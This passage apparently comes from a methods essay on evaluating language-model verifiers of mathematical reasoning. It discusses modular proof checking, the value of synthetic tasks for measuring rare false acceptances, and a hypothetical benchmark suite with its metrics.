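Barkallah and colleagues propose a looser format in ordinary language. A model divides a proof into modules that state their premises and conclusions, then checks each one separately. In one olympiad solution, a lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all nonzero members have the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. The error became easy to see once the premise stood next to the conclusion. On 100 research papers with known errors, this method found clearly more of the errors than reading the whole proof. But the checker is again a language model, and rewriting the proof as modules may change the argument, so this format can help a verifier but can't supply exact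 labels.

### The case for simple tasks

The time needed to label Hard2Verify is also a reason to use synthetic tasks such as brackets and Sudoku. At 16 minutes per step, labeling a million steps would take more than 260,000 hours, while a short program can label the same number of column addition steps with very little compute.

Being able to generate many test cases easily matters most for measuring rare errors. If a verifier accepts none of 200 faulty solutions, its true rate of false acceptance could still be about 1.5%, which would be a serious problem for a system that tries thousands of candidates. If it accepts none of 30,000, the upper limit falls to 0.01%.

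Simple tasks can also isolate the effect of a single factor, such as length, which the comparison between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify couldn't do. A model can't have memorized the answers to new problems, but it may have seen thousands of similar ones and learned a procedure that works only for them.

A failure on a simple task is often more informative than a success. A verifier that accepts dropped carries shouldn't grade engineering calculations, but catching every dropped carry doesn't show that a verifier would also catch a wrong assumption. However, a low score doesn't always reflect real mistakes by the verifier. In word sorting, a good verifier can lose points because its standard for a complete step differs from the annotators'.

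### A sample suite

The suite below is a hypothetical example, and its sizes are only plausible starting points. It combines three puzzles with formal proofs and expert-labeled mathematics.

| Task | Training range | Held-out lengths | Held-out family | Source of labels | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching | Up to 32 brackets | 64 and 128 | Nested text tags | Program that tracks open brackets | Same trace, one bracket in the problem changed |
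| Graph colouring | 8–15 points | 30 and 60 | Sudoku | Program that finds clashes, and a solver that tests whether the colouring can be finished | One clash early in a long trace |
| Planning (Blocksworld) | Up to 8 moves | 16 and 32 | Delivery routes | Simulator that runs each move | A move that an earlier one has made impossible |
| Formal proof | Up to 10 steps | 30 | A new field of mathematics | Lean, with counterexamples for false steps | One necessary assumption removed |
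| Olympiad mathematics | Up to 8 steps | 15 or more | Geometry | Two experts per solution | Wrong solutions written to convince the verifier |

Six models would write the traces, three for training and three only for testing. The test models would include one stronger than any of the training models and one from the verifier's own family. Most errors would be ones the models made themselves, and inserted errors would be kept in a separate group. For a harder test of transfer, the verifier could train on four tasks and be tested on the fifth. The formal part would also include pairs of ordinary and formal statements, and experts would judge whether the two statements in each pair mean the same thing.

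The puzzles and formal proofs could each have 1,000 correct and 1,000 faulty traces for every condition. The expert-labeled part would have to be much smaller, because labeling 1,000 solutions at the pace of Hard2Verify would take at least 2,500 hours, or twice that with two independent experts.

For each condition, the results would include:

- the share of faulty solutions the verifier accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects, for single steps as well as whole solutions
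- how often it locates the first error, after reading the same labeling rules as the annotators
- its precision when 50%, 30% and 5% of the solutions are correct
- its scores with the problem hidden and with the wrong problem attached
- the quality of the solutions it picks from 1, 16, 128 and 2,048 candidates, relative to an exact checker's picks, as Reddy M and Karmakar measured it
- the compute it uses per verdict, and the compute spent on searching for adversarial cases

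A single average over these conditions would mislead. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from every generator, but accepts 2% of incorrect ones from familiar generators and 12% from new ones. If 30% of the solutions are correct, its precision is 95% on familiar generators and 76% on new ones. Averaging the two false positive rates gives a precision of 85%, which is wrong for both groups.
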